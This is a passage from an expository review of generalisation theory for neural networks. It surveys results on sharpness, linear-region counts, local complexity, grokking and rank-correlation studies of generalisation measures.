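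To see how the rates depend on depth, they considered data with no preferred direction, in which a share ε^α of the points lies within ε of the unit sphere. A small α means most points are close to the sphere. They proved that the worst-case gap for such data shrinks no faster than n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)). With nine inputs, this gives the following.

| α | Share of data within 0.1 of the sphere | Data needed to halve the error, at least |
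|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 10% | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 79% | 2⁴¹ (about 2 trillion) times |
| 0 (on the sphere) | 100% | no amount is enough |

The guarantees are much better for data on low-dimensional pieces. If the data come from several m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to constants that may depend on the dimension of that space. For data on lines, halving the gap takes at most 64 times as much data, whether the surrounding space has 10 dimensions or 500. On a single line, a boundary is a point, so there are no longer many directions in which it can cut off a few data points.

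Liang, Cloninger and colleagues compared the two extremes in 50 dimensions, using the same training method and initial weights. With data on a sphere, the network fitted the noise and had an error of 1.02 against the true function. With data on a union of 20 lines, the error was 0.07. Most neurons in the sphere network were active on less than 10% of the data, while many in the line network were active on 10–40%. In another test, with 30,000 inputs and labels from the same function, a network quickly fitted random Gaussian inputs exactly but resisted overfitting on handwritten digits for tens of thousands of steps. Among the digits, the errors were larger at shallow points.

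Convolutional networks also reduce shattering, because they apply the same neuron to many small patches of an image, and the neuron's boundary has to separate patches instead of whole images. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* that for two-layer convolutional networks with small patches, the gap shrinks at about n^(−1/6) on a high-dimensional sphere, where fully connected networks have no guarantee. But if a hyperplane can isolate single patches, a flat convolutional network can also fit arbitrary labels. Patches from CIFAR-10 photographs turned out to be concentrated and hard to isolate.

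### When the flattest solutions do generalise

A more favourable result covers only the flattest solutions, not every solution below the stability ceiling. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) study multi-index models, in which the label depends on the input only through a few directions. For example, in y = max(0, θ₁ · x) + max(0, θ₂ · x), x may have thousands of coordinates, but only its components along θ₁ and θ₂ affect y. The paper considers bias-free two-layer networks that fit the training data exactly, and measures sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

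For a ReLU network and Gaussian inputs, the lowest trace that rescaling can reach is about

√d · Σ |aᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖

This sum has no factor g. Without biases, every activation boundary passes through the origin, so every neuron is active on about half of the data and none can isolate a few points. In this setting, flatness is essentially the same as low norm, and weight decay limits the same sum.

Vardhan and colleagues first showed that rescaling cannot make every bad solution flat. If the incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to the directions that determine the labels, the trace is at least about √n times the minimum, where n is the number of training points. For 10,000 points, that is a factor of about 100. They then proved that the flattest solutions have a small test error when the labels come from a sum of functions that each depend on one direction. The excess error shrinks as a power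 of n, at best as n^(−1/2).

This second theorem requires strong assumptions. The number of training points, n, must equal the number of inputs, and a network of the same type must be able to represent the target almost perfectly. The standard deviation of the noise must be below about 1/√(mn), where m is the number of neurons. For 10,000 points and 20,000 neurons, this limit is about 0.00007. The formal statement also requires every outgoing weight to stay below a specific limit, which is a stricter condition than keeping the trace within a constant factor of its minimum. Training chooses a network after seeing the data, but the guarantee holds with high probability only for one given network, not for all the flattest networks at once.

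In Vardhan and colleagues' experiments with ReLU and a sum of five single-direction functions, flatter solutions had lower test error. With only one direction, this relationship no longer held for ReLU, and the flattest solutions generalised badly. The researchers attribute this to neurons that were too similar to one another, which violates one of their assumptions.

This is consistent with the results on shattering, which concern the worst solution below a fixed ceiling on sharpness when a network with biases is fitted to noisy labels. Vardhan and colleagues instead consider the flattest exact fits to almost noiseless labels. When n equals d, the upper bound of Liang, Qiao and colleagues is too weak to be informative about such networks.

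The further claim by Vardhan and colleagues, that their results extend to networks with biases, is doubtful. An earlier counterexample, in which some of the flattest solutions memorise, requires every training point to be a corner of the data's convex hull. They argue that Gaussian inputs rarely meet this condition, but any d points in general position in d dimensions do. A network with biases can then give each point its own neuron, active on no other training point. If the labels are max(0, θ · x), this memorising network has a trace of about 0.8√d, compared with √d for the single neuron that generated the labels. It is therefore flatter, even though it outputs zero for almost every new input.

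### Deep networks and classification losses

All the generalisation theorems in this section concern networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's data, and the shape of that data changes during training. Even if the original inputs lie on low-dimensional pieces, a hidden layer could spread them out so that later neurons can isolate them, or make them harder to isolate. Liang, Singh and colleagues leave this problem open. The pyramid example also shows that limits on stable shallow networks need not apply to deeper ones.

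The theorems on shattering and multi-index models also assume squared loss. For logistic loss, Qiao and Wang proved that arbitrarily flat solutions can overfit even with one input. They also proved that the generalisation gap goes to zero if the outputs stay bounded and the norm of the weights grows more slowly than n. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to the flat memorising solutions, especially with many training points. Their positive results do not cover networks with more than one input.

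Some experimental evidence exists for deeper networks. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 10,000 photographs of cars and trucks. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split each run in two and halved the step size η in one branch, which doubled that branch's ceiling on sharpness. Under squared loss, the branch with the original ceiling learned artificially shifted images and deliberately mislabelled images faster than the other branch, but learned typical and borderline images more slowly. Under cross-entropy, it learned only the mislabelled images faster.

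In a smaller controlled experiment, Kwag and colleagues found rarely active neurons with large weights that fitted a group of unusual inputs, as in neural shattering. The group benefited from training at the ceiling when all its images were shifted in a common direction, but the advantage largely disappeared when each image was shifted the same distance in a random direction.

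## Observation: linear regions and generalisation in trained networks

The theorems so far limit how strongly a network's function can bend, but not how many linear pieces it has. Several groups have counted the linear regions of trained networks and compared the counts with performance on new data. Their results depend heavily on what they counted and which networks they compared.

### How to count regions

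Each neuron is either on or off, so N neurons have 2ᴺ conceivable on–off patterns, but many of these never occur for any input. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found all the patterns that do occur in some tiny networks. They used mixed-integer programming, a search method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, let u be the vector of outputs from the previous layer. The program requires

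w · u + b = h − h′, 0 ≤ h ≤ Mz, 0 ≤ h′ ≤ M(1 − z),

where z is 0 or 1 and M is a large constant. If z = 1, then h′ must be zero, and the neuron is on with output h. If z = 0, then h must be zero, and the neuron is off. Each combination of z-values that some input can satisfy is one region, and the solver lists all of them.

The networks classified 784-pixel MNIST digits using 22 hidden neurons in two layers. For four of these designs, the table gives an upper bound on the number of regions and the median time taken to count them, relative to the first design.

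| Neurons in first and second layer | Upper bound on regions | Relative counting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 21 | 23 | 1 |
| 4 and 18 | 9,109 | 75 |
| 11 and 11 | 2,449,868 | 62,000 |
| 18 and 4 | 4,192,510 | 340,000 |

A narrow first layer restricts the layers after it. If it has only one neuron, the later neurons all depend on a single number, so their boundaries in the space of images are parallel. With wider first layers, counting the linear regions soon takes a great deal of computation, and networks of practical size have thousands of times as many neurons.

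Counting linear regions is much easier along a line. The count starts with the whole line as a single interval and adds the neurons one at a time, from the first layer to the last. Within each existing interval, the new neuron's input is a linear function of position, so the neuron can switch on or off at most once. It splits the interval if its input has different signs at the two ends.

An example from Serra and colleagues has one input x and two neurons in the first layer, with outputs a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 1 − x). These neurons switch on or off at x = 0 and x = 1 respectively. A neuron in the second layer computes max(0, 4a + 2b − 3). To the left of 0, 4a + 2b − 3 equals −2x − 1, which is zero at −0.5. Between 0 and 1 it equals 2x − 1, which is zero at 0.5. To the right of 1 it equals 4x − 3, which is positive. The second-layer neuron therefore switches twice, and the three neurons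 create five intervals with different on–off patterns, whereas three neurons in a single layer could create at most four.

If the network's output is a multiple of the third neuron's output, it is zero from −0.5 to 0.5, so the kink at 0 disappears and only four linear regions remain. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that a network never has more linear regions than on–off regions, and that the two numbers are very similar for almost all settings of the weights. Most experimenters therefore count on–off patterns.

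The same procedure works on a plane, with polygons instead of intervals. A neuron splits a polygon if the neuron's input has different signs at two of the corners. SplineCam, a program from 2023, computes exactly where each neuron switches on such a plane. In three or more dimensions, the number of pieces quickly becomes too large.

For bigger networks, some researchers sample points along a path and count how many neurons switch between neighbouring points, but this can miss narrow regions. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) avoid most of these errors by calculating how far one can move along the path before each neuron switches, then jumping to the nearest switch and repeating. The method finds every region longer than a minimum step, which they set to 0.000001. About 2% of the regions they found were no longer than that.

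*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) looks only near data points. It draws perpendicular axes (typically 25) in random directions through a data point and marks the two points on each axis at a small distance r from the data point. It then counts the neurons that are on at some of these 50 points and off at others. The count is of boundaries, not regions, and it is approximate beyond the first layer because earlier layers distort the shape formed by the 50 points. The probe also covers little of the space around the data point. With 784 inputs, a boundary in a random direction typically has to pass within about 0.08r of the data point to be counted.

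### Far below the maximum

The maximum number of linear regions in a ReLU network grows exponentially with depth. Serra and colleagues proved that, with one input and at least three neurons per layer, the exact maximum is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the widths of the layers. Three layers of 32 neurons can thus cut a line into 33³ = 35,937 pieces, while a single layer of 96 neurons can cut it into only 97. This growth was long a popular explanation for the success of deep networks.

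Reaching the maximum number of linear regions requires very special weights. Telgarsky constructed a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons, so 34 neurons are enough for 1,024 teeth. But Hanin and Rolnick (*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, 2019) found that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and biases destroys most of the sawtooth structure.

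They proved that random networks typically have far fewer regions. Consider a short stretch of a line with length dx. If a neuron's input, leaving out its bias, has slope s there, it changes by |s|dx over the stretch. The neuron switches within the stretch only if the random bias places its threshold inside that narrow range, which has probability |s|ρdx, where ρ is the probability density of the bias at that value. The expected number of boundaries per unit of length is therefore at most

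Σ E[|s| ρ],

where the sum covers all neurons. It becomes an exact formula if one leaves out neurons whose output has no active route to the network's output. If the slope never exceeds 1 and each bias has an independent standard normal distribution, ρ is at most about 0.4. A thousand neurons then create at most 400 boundaries per unit of length on average, whether they sit in one layer or in ten.

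The number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons, not exponentially with depth, as long as the slopes and the bias densities stay within fixed limits. They do at initialisation if the layers are wide enough, but this isn't guaranteed after training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the exact number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image, using 100 lines in each of six runs. At initialisation, the number of regions was very close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to its initial value for all 20 epochs, or passes through the training data.

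The distance from a random input to the nearest boundary changed little as well. Multiplied by the number of neurons, it stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5, so in a network of 192 neurons the distance itself was between about 0.002 and 0.008. It first grew and then shrank as test accuracy improved. Hanin and Rolnick suggested that networks learn general patterns while the regions expand and memorise individual examples while the regions contract, but they called this speculation.

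Their companion paper extends the result to higher dimensions. With d inputs, the average number of regions in a given volume is at most proportional to Nᵈ/d!, where N is the number of neurons. For a plane this suggests N²/2 regions, which is 4,608 for three layers of 32 neurons. The networks started with about that many.

In the companion paper, Hanin and Rolnick also tested memorisation directly. They trained a 96-neuron network on MNIST after replacing varying shares of the labels with random ones, and repeated each experiment 40 times. Fitting more random labels increased the number of regions along a line only slightly. Networks that memorised random labels for points in a plane also ended up with somewhat more regions, but never more than a small multiple of the initial number. A network trained entirely on random labels can only guess on new images, so networks with similar numbers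 of regions can differ greatly in how well they generalise.

### Region counts and test performance

Serra and colleagues compared exact region counts with test error for their tiny MNIST networks. They trained ten networks for each of the 21 ways of dividing 22 neurons between two layers, and counted all the regions in the space of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Among networks with at least four neurons in each layer, those with more regions tended to have lower error on both the training and test images. Networks with a very narrow layer could have many regions and still perform badly.

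This is weak evidence that additional regions improve generalisation. The networks were so small that even fitting the training data was difficult, and the comparison is of error, not the gap between test and training error. Moving neurons from one layer to the other also changes how much information can pass through the network, which could affect both the region count and the error.

A much larger study avoided the problem of poor fits. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained 335,671 fully connected networks on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied nearly everything:

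| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 1 to 65,536, in powers of two |
| Depth | 2 to 65 layers |
| Activation function | ReLU and four others |
| Optimiser | SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp, L-BFGS |
| Step size | 0.01, 0.005, 0.0005 |
| Batch size | 128, 512, or the full training set |
| Scale of initial weights | 0.5, 1, 4 or 8 times the default |
| Training labels | correct or random |

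The main comparison included only networks that fitted all the training data, or at least 99.9% of it for CIFAR-100. This left 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100. One measure was the size of the input gradient, which is how strongly the predicted class probabilities respond to small changes in the pixels of a test image. The other was the number of transitions, which is how often neurons switch along a closed path made by shifting a test image sideways, with about a million points sampled on each path.

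Networks with larger input gradients tended to have larger generalisation gaps on every dataset tested, but the number of transitions showed no general relationship with the gap. Novak and colleagues attribute this to network size, because the number of neurons strongly affects the number of transitions. This is expected from Hanin and Rolnick's result, since if the count is roughly proportional to the number of neurons, comparing networks of very different sizes mostly compares their sizes. The best-performing CIFAR-10 network had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest network that could fit the data, so a large count need not be a bad sign.

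Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. The gap was smaller with correct labels than with random ones, with data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images) than without it, with ReLU than with an activation function that levels off, and with small batches than with the full training set. The network with the smaller gap had the smaller input gradient in all four comparisons, and fewer transitions in all but the last.

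These pairs are better evidence than the pooled comparison because they hold size constant. They suggest that, within one design, changes that improve generalisation often reduce the number of boundaries near the data. However, random labels and data augmentation change the function the network has to learn, so the lower count may be a by-product of an easier or smoother task.

Training also changed where the boundaries lay. In a 20-layer network trained on MNIST, Novak and colleagues followed ellipses through three training images and found that both the input gradient and the density of transitions dropped sharply near the images. Along random ellipses far from the data, the input gradient stayed uniform. Most boundaries counted over a large part of the input space would therefore be far from any realistic image.

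### Why a raw count misleads

A count gives every boundary equal weight, even if the function barely bends there. Gamba and colleagues compared the count with a measure that takes the strength of the bends into account. They draw a straight line between the network's outputs at the two ends of a path and add up the distance between this line and the actual output:

absolute deviation = ∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx,

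where a is the straight line. The three-neuron function from the background section equals 0 at x = 0 and at x = 4. In between it rises to 1 and falls to −1, so its absolute deviation is 2. If we multiply the function by 0.01, it keeps all its regions but its absolute deviation falls to 0.02.

They trained two convolutional networks, VGG8 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and measured both quantities along 1,024 closed paths. Each path joined a training image to slightly shifted copies of that image. They then compared pairs of training set-ups. One set-up in each pair required a more strongly nonlinear function, for instance because the network had to fit random labels. The table gives the share of paths on which each measure was higher for that set-up.

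| Comparison | VGG8, deviation | VGG8, region count | ResNet18, deviation | ResNet18, region count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random labels against none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 60% random labels against none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| 100% random labels against none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No data augmentation against augmentation | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |

Noisy labels reduced the number of regions on almost every path for VGG8 but increased it on most paths for ResNet18. The apparent effect of memorisation on the region count therefore depends on the network. The rank correlation between region count and absolute deviation was weak. For CIFAR-10 it ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and training set-up.

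The number of regions also fails to track test error as networks become wider. Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. As width grew, test error fell, rose to a peak at the width where the network could just fit all the training labels, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Absolute deviation also peaked at that width and then declined, but the number of regions increased throughout. The widest networks had the most regions yet lower test error than networks at the peak, because neighbouring regions had become more alike.

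This agrees with the one-input theorem, which permits any number of small kinks. Absolute deviation has its own weakness, because multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten increases it tenfold without changing any predicted label. Gamba and colleagues present the measure as a way to test region counts, not as a new predictor of generalisation.

More regions can also accompany better performance, so there is no general rule that fewer are better. In an April 2026 study of self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data, accuracy was 88.0% with 12,817 regions and 83.5% with 4,297. A richer function may help when the task is hard enough, just as more regions seemed to help the tiny networks of Serra and colleagues.

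### Boundaries moving during training

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers first noticed it in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. Humayun and colleagues argue that a similar effect, which they call delayed robustness, is common in ordinary training. In delayed robustness, accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a wrong prediction, starts to rise long after accuracy on normal test images has levelled off.

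In one experiment, a four-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons per layer was trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on adversarial examples began to improve after roughly 10,000 steps. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 also began to improve on adversarial examples after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy on them almost equalled its accuracy on normal test images.

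During these runs, local complexity, which here means the number of boundaries that pass close to a data point, usually went through three phases. It fell at the start, rose until the network fitted the training data, and later fell again. The last decline always began before the delayed improvement in generalisation or robustness. It occurred around training images, test images and random points alike, so the boundaries had to be gathering somewhere else. Exact pictures of two-dimensional slices, made with SplineCam, showed that the boundaries concentrated around the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, and left the training images in large linear regions.

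Such an arrangement makes sense for a classifier. The network's output needs to change quickly where one class gives way to another and can stay simple elsewhere. Humayun and colleagues go further and claim that the migration of the boundaries is the cause of grokking. Their evidence for this is mainly that the two coincide, both within a run and when they changed the training set-up:

| Change | Effect on delayed robustness |
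|---|---|
| Wider network (MNIST, from 20 to 2,000 neurons per layer) | earlier |
| Deeper network (MNIST, from 2 to 6 layers) | earlier |
| Larger batches (CIFAR-10, from 64 to 512) | earlier |
| More training images with correct labels (MNIST, from 1,000 to 60,000) | earlier |
| More training images with random labels (MNIST, from 1,000 to 60,000) | later |
| Batch normalisation (CIFAR-10) | absent or much later |

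Each of these changes affects many aspects of training, so none of them can show that moving the boundaries alone would improve the network. Batch normalisation, for example, pulls boundaries towards the training data, but it also changes the effective step size and the scale of the weights. Weight decay had no consistent effect on the timing of the migration.

Two of their results also count against a simple link with generalisation. In the ordinary training runs, accuracy on normal test images had already levelled off when the boundaries began to move away from the data. The migration came too late to explain why those networks generalised, although it may help explain why they later became robust. When the labels were random, the boundaries also moved away from the training images, though later than in the ordinary runs, so migration is not sufficient for generalisation.

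The evidence is stronger for runs with true grokking. Humayun and colleagues produced these by multiplying an MNIST network's initial weights by eight, and found the same migration. They also saw local complexity fall when a transformer learned modular addition. That network used GELU, so the measure tracked where neurons' inputs changed sign rather than the edges of linear regions. All the experiments used the Adam optimiser, and none tested how SAM affects the migration. No theory yet explains why the migration happens so late.

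### A mathematical definition of local complexity

A count at one fixed setting of the weights can change abruptly when a boundary moves slightly. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, avoid this by adding a little random noise to every bias and averaging. Around each input x they take a small ball and divide the expected size of the boundaries inside it (their number in one dimension, their length in two, their area in three) by the volume of the ball. The limit for ever smaller balls is the density of boundaries at x, and its average over the data distribution is the local complexity, LC. It is given by

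LC ≈ Σ E[‖∇z(x)‖ ρ(z(x)) 1(x)],

where the sum covers all neurons, z is a neuron's input without its bias, and ρ is the density of its noisy bias. The factor 1(x) is 1 if the neuron has an active route to the output and 0 otherwise. This is essentially Hanin and Rolnick's formula, but it describes one particular trained network near its data instead of an average over random networks.

For a single neuron that switches at x = 0, with an incoming weight of 1 and bias noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density is about 4.0 at x = 0 and 0.54 at x = 0.2. If rescaling halves the incoming weight, the density at x = 0.2 rises to 1.21, because the same bias noise now moves the boundary twice as far. Local complexity in this sense therefore depends on the scale of the weights, which is also a weakness of raw sharpness but not of the number of regions.

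Patel and Montúfar derive several bounds from the formula. One concerns total variation, TV, which they define as the average size of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. For any layer, the output can change only if that layer's neurons change. The output gradient is therefore at most the sum of the gradients of those neurons' inputs, multiplied by the largest factor by which the remaining layers can amplify a change. Since the formula for LC contains the same neuron gradients, this leads to a bound of the form

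TV ≤ K(LC + correction terms),

where K is proportional to the largest of these amplification factors. If K and the corrections stay moderate, a network with few boundaries near its data must also have a small input gradient there. This could explain why the networks of Humayun and colleagues became more robust when the boundaries moved away. Patel and Montúfar repeated a similar experiment, training a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, and found that local complexity and total variation both fell late in training as robustness improved. In other runs the relationship was more complicated, because the amplification factors also changed.

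Another bound concerns the rank of each layer's response to its input, which is the number of independent directions in which a small change in the input can change the layer's features. For layers of given width and with limited gradients, a lower rank forces lower local complexity. Patel and Montúfar observed rank and local complexity both falling suddenly in a network trained to map one set of Gaussian data to another. They also found that stronger weight decay usually led to lower local complexity, as expected from a formula that contains the neurons' gradients.

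None of these results bounds the generalisation gap, which is left to future work. Novak and colleagues found that smaller input gradients go with smaller gaps, but adding this finding would not complete a proof, because it is only a correlation. Weight decay is also a possible common cause, since it can reduce local complexity and the generalisation gap by separate routes.

The number of linear regions near a fixed set of data can change greatly while the total stays the same. For example, Hanin and Rolnick point out that multiplying all the biases of a ReLU network by 10 puts the boundaries ten times as far from the origin without changing their arrangement. Evidence about boundaries near the data, such as that of Humayun and colleagues, therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that region counts along whole lines hardly change during training.

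### Decision regions are a different quantity

Among region counts, the number of decision regions has the strongest correlation with generalisation. A decision region is a connected set of inputs that receive the same predicted label. Li, Xu and colleagues counted these regions in networks trained with different settings, such as step size and batch size. Networks with fewer decision regions tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of 0.98 within a single architecture and 0.93 across all architectures.

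A network can have many linear regions but very few decision regions. Adding 10 to the three-neuron function from the background section makes it positive everywhere. It still has four linear regions, but the number of decision regions falls from four to one. The number of linear regions does set an upper limit on the number of decision regions. Within one on–off region all the outputs are linear, so the inputs for which a given class has the highest output form a single convex piece. With ten classes, each on–off region can contain at most ten decision regions. This limit is too loose to be useful in practice, because a plane with 4,608 on–off regions could have anywhere from one to 46,080 decision regions.

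Decision regions are also much more directly connected to test accuracy, which depends only on the predicted labels. Suppose a network has memorised a photograph of a cat mislabelled as a dog. If it labels the surrounding images correctly, the photograph lies on an island of its own in a two-dimensional slice. Memorising many such exceptions creates many islands, and new images that fall on them will get the wrong label. The network needs enough linear regions to form these islands, but it may have had more than enough before training began.

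Li, Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects larger step sizes with fewer decision regions. This could explain part of the correlation, but it also makes the correlation harder to interpret. If step size affects both the number of decision regions and the generalisation gap, the two will be correlated across networks trained with different step sizes even if neither affects the other. The same difficulty applies to linear regions, since large steps in the one-input simulations of Qiao and colleagues reduced both the number of regions within the data's range and the fitting of noise.

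Comparing networks with the same architecture and step size would remove some of these common causes, but also much of the variation in region counts. Most of the measurements also come from small networks or a few small-image datasets, where counting is feasible, and the opposite results for VGG8 and ResNet18 show that findings from one architecture may not hold for another.

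## Observation: sharpness and generalisation across many trained networks

Researchers can estimate sharpness in networks far too large to count their linear regions exactly. They usually train many networks with different settings, such as step size, depth and weight decay, and then test whether the sharper ones generalise worse. The results of the large studies conflict, partly because the studies vary different settings and measure sharpness over different distances.

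### Comparing networks by rank

Most of these studies use Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which depends only on the order of the networks. It takes every pair of networks and checks whether the sharper one also has the larger generalisation gap:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

A τ of 1 means sharpness orders every pair correctly, −1 means it orders every pair wrongly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. Suppose networks A, B, C and D have gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and sharpness values of 1, 2, 4 and 3. Sharpness orders five of the six pairs correctly and only C and D wrongly, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

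A high τ can still be misleading if the networks differ in many ways at once. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) designed the study in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* around this problem. They chose seven settings (batch size, dropout, step size, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), gave each three values, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. With repeated runs and a second dataset, of house numbers, they trained over 10,000 networks and tested more than 40 measures. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the remaining training loss could have predicted the generalisation gap by itself.

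A measure that records a network's depth perfectly but gives random values to networks of equal depth would have a τ of 0.362 in this collection, only because depth strongly affects the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differ in only one setting. For step size, they held the other six settings fixed, calculated τ for the three networks that remained, and averaged the result over all combinations of those six settings. They did the same for each of the other settings, and Ψ is the average of the seven scores. The depth measure's Ψ is only 0.11, because it is uninformative about six of the seven settings.

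### Large studies of sharpness alone

Jiang and colleagues found that measures based on sharpness did best overall. One divides the size of the weights by the largest perturbation that keeps training error at or below 10%. Another scales each weight's perturbation to the size of that weight, as adaptive sharpness does, and takes the inverse of the largest perturbation that keeps the error within the limit. The table gives their scores and the score for ranking networks by the setting itself, with the values the researchers expected to work better placed first (for example, larger step sizes before smaller ones).

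| Setting varied | Sharpness | Sharpness scaled to the weights | Ranking by the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.542 | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | −0.359 | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Step size | 0.716 | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.591 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.185 | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.398 | 0.516 | – |

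A Ψ of 0.516 is a good score; for comparison, the true generalisation gap with random noise of two percentage points added scored 0.487. The number of weights scored −0.154, and a well-known bound based on the norms of the layers scored −0.434, so networks that looked worse by these two measures tended to generalise better.

The last column makes the result less impressive. For step size and weight decay, sharpness predicted the gap only slightly better than the setting itself did, and for batch size, depth and dropout it predicted the gap less well. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, almost always reduced the gap, but the first sharpness measure tended to rise with dropout.

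A measure can also do well on average but fail completely in some comparisons. One that is always right in nine comparisons and always wrong in the tenth is right 90% of the time on average, but it must be flawed as an explanation. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore judged 24 measures by their worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). In each comparison, they changed one thing (step size, width, depth, the amount of training data or the dataset), trained ten networks with each setting and checked how each measure ordered all 100 pairs. Across 1.6 million such evaluations, every measure ordered all the pairs wrongly in at least one comparison.

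Some of the failures were clustered. A flatness measure from PAC-Bayes theory was good at predicting the effect of going from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data. When only the step size changed, measures based on the norm of the weights did better than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the high sharpness scores in the table above.

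Differences in study design could explain some of this disagreement. Most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, while Dziugaite and colleagues' did not. Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation gap was no larger than random variation between runs. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained, so many of the pairs in the earlier study may have had no real difference to predict. However, a worst-case standard is very strict, because it rejects a measure for one failure among thousands of comparisons, even if the measure is useful in nearly all the others.

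Both studies used fairly small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied transformers and larger datasets, and used adaptive sharpness so that rescaling could not distort the results. Their main measure was the largest rise in loss when no weight changes by more than 0.2% of its size. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples, which should have made the task easier than in the earlier studies.

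They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with generalisation, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. In 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and BERT, a language model. Across the study, sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the step size than with generalisation. In several cases, the sharper networks did consistently better on test data that differed from the training data. Kaur and colleagues had also reported that the largest Hessian eigenvalue does not always predict generalisation.

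Sharpness could correlate with test accuracy, positively or negatively, without affecting it, because both may depend on step size. Suppose that larger steps always lead to flatter minima. Flatter networks will then do better on tasks where larger steps improve test accuracy, and worse on tasks where larger steps reduce it, perhaps by erasing useful features learned earlier.

Cross-entropy, like the logistic loss, becomes flatter as a network grows more confident. Adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for this, because doubling all the outputs changes the function. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements after dividing each example's outputs by their spread across the classes, but this did not produce a positive correlation in the vision transformers. In a simple model where they knew what determined generalisation, different definitions of sharpness followed completely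 different trends, and the right definition depended on the data.

### Pairing sharpness with complexity

Sharpness alone might fail to predict generalisation because it leaves out the complexity of the network. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on both, so they guarantee little for a flat network that is very complex. Jiang and colleagues had tested formulas that combine the two, but removing the norm of the weights from these formulas made little difference. Cheng and colleagues suspected that combining the two into a single number had lost information, so they kept them separate.

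They predict that one network will have a smaller gap than another only when it is both flatter and less complex. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these predictions that are wrong. The table adds a complexity measure and a second sharpness measure to the four invented networks from the start of this section.

| Network | Gap | Complexity | Sharpness, large perturbations | Sharpness, tiny perturbations |
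|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With large perturbations, A is flatter and simpler than B, C and D, and B is flatter and simpler than D. All four predictions are correct, so the contradiction rate is 0%. The other two pairs, B with C and C with D, give no prediction. Tiny perturbations give only three predictions. B and C should both have smaller gaps than D, which is correct, but C should also have a smaller gap than B, which is wrong. The contradiction rate is therefore 33%.

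Cheng and colleagues calculated this rate for 16 pairs of measures, combining four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. They trained at least 48 networks for each of 12 combinations of dataset, architecture and optimiser, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. Two of the sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, which describe curvature at a point. The other two use perturbations of a set size. The version that corresponds to the trace is the average of

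[L(θ + σ|θ|δ) − L(θ)] / σ²

where δ is random noise drawn separately for each weight from a standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a typical weight changes by about half its size, and about 2% of the weights change sign.

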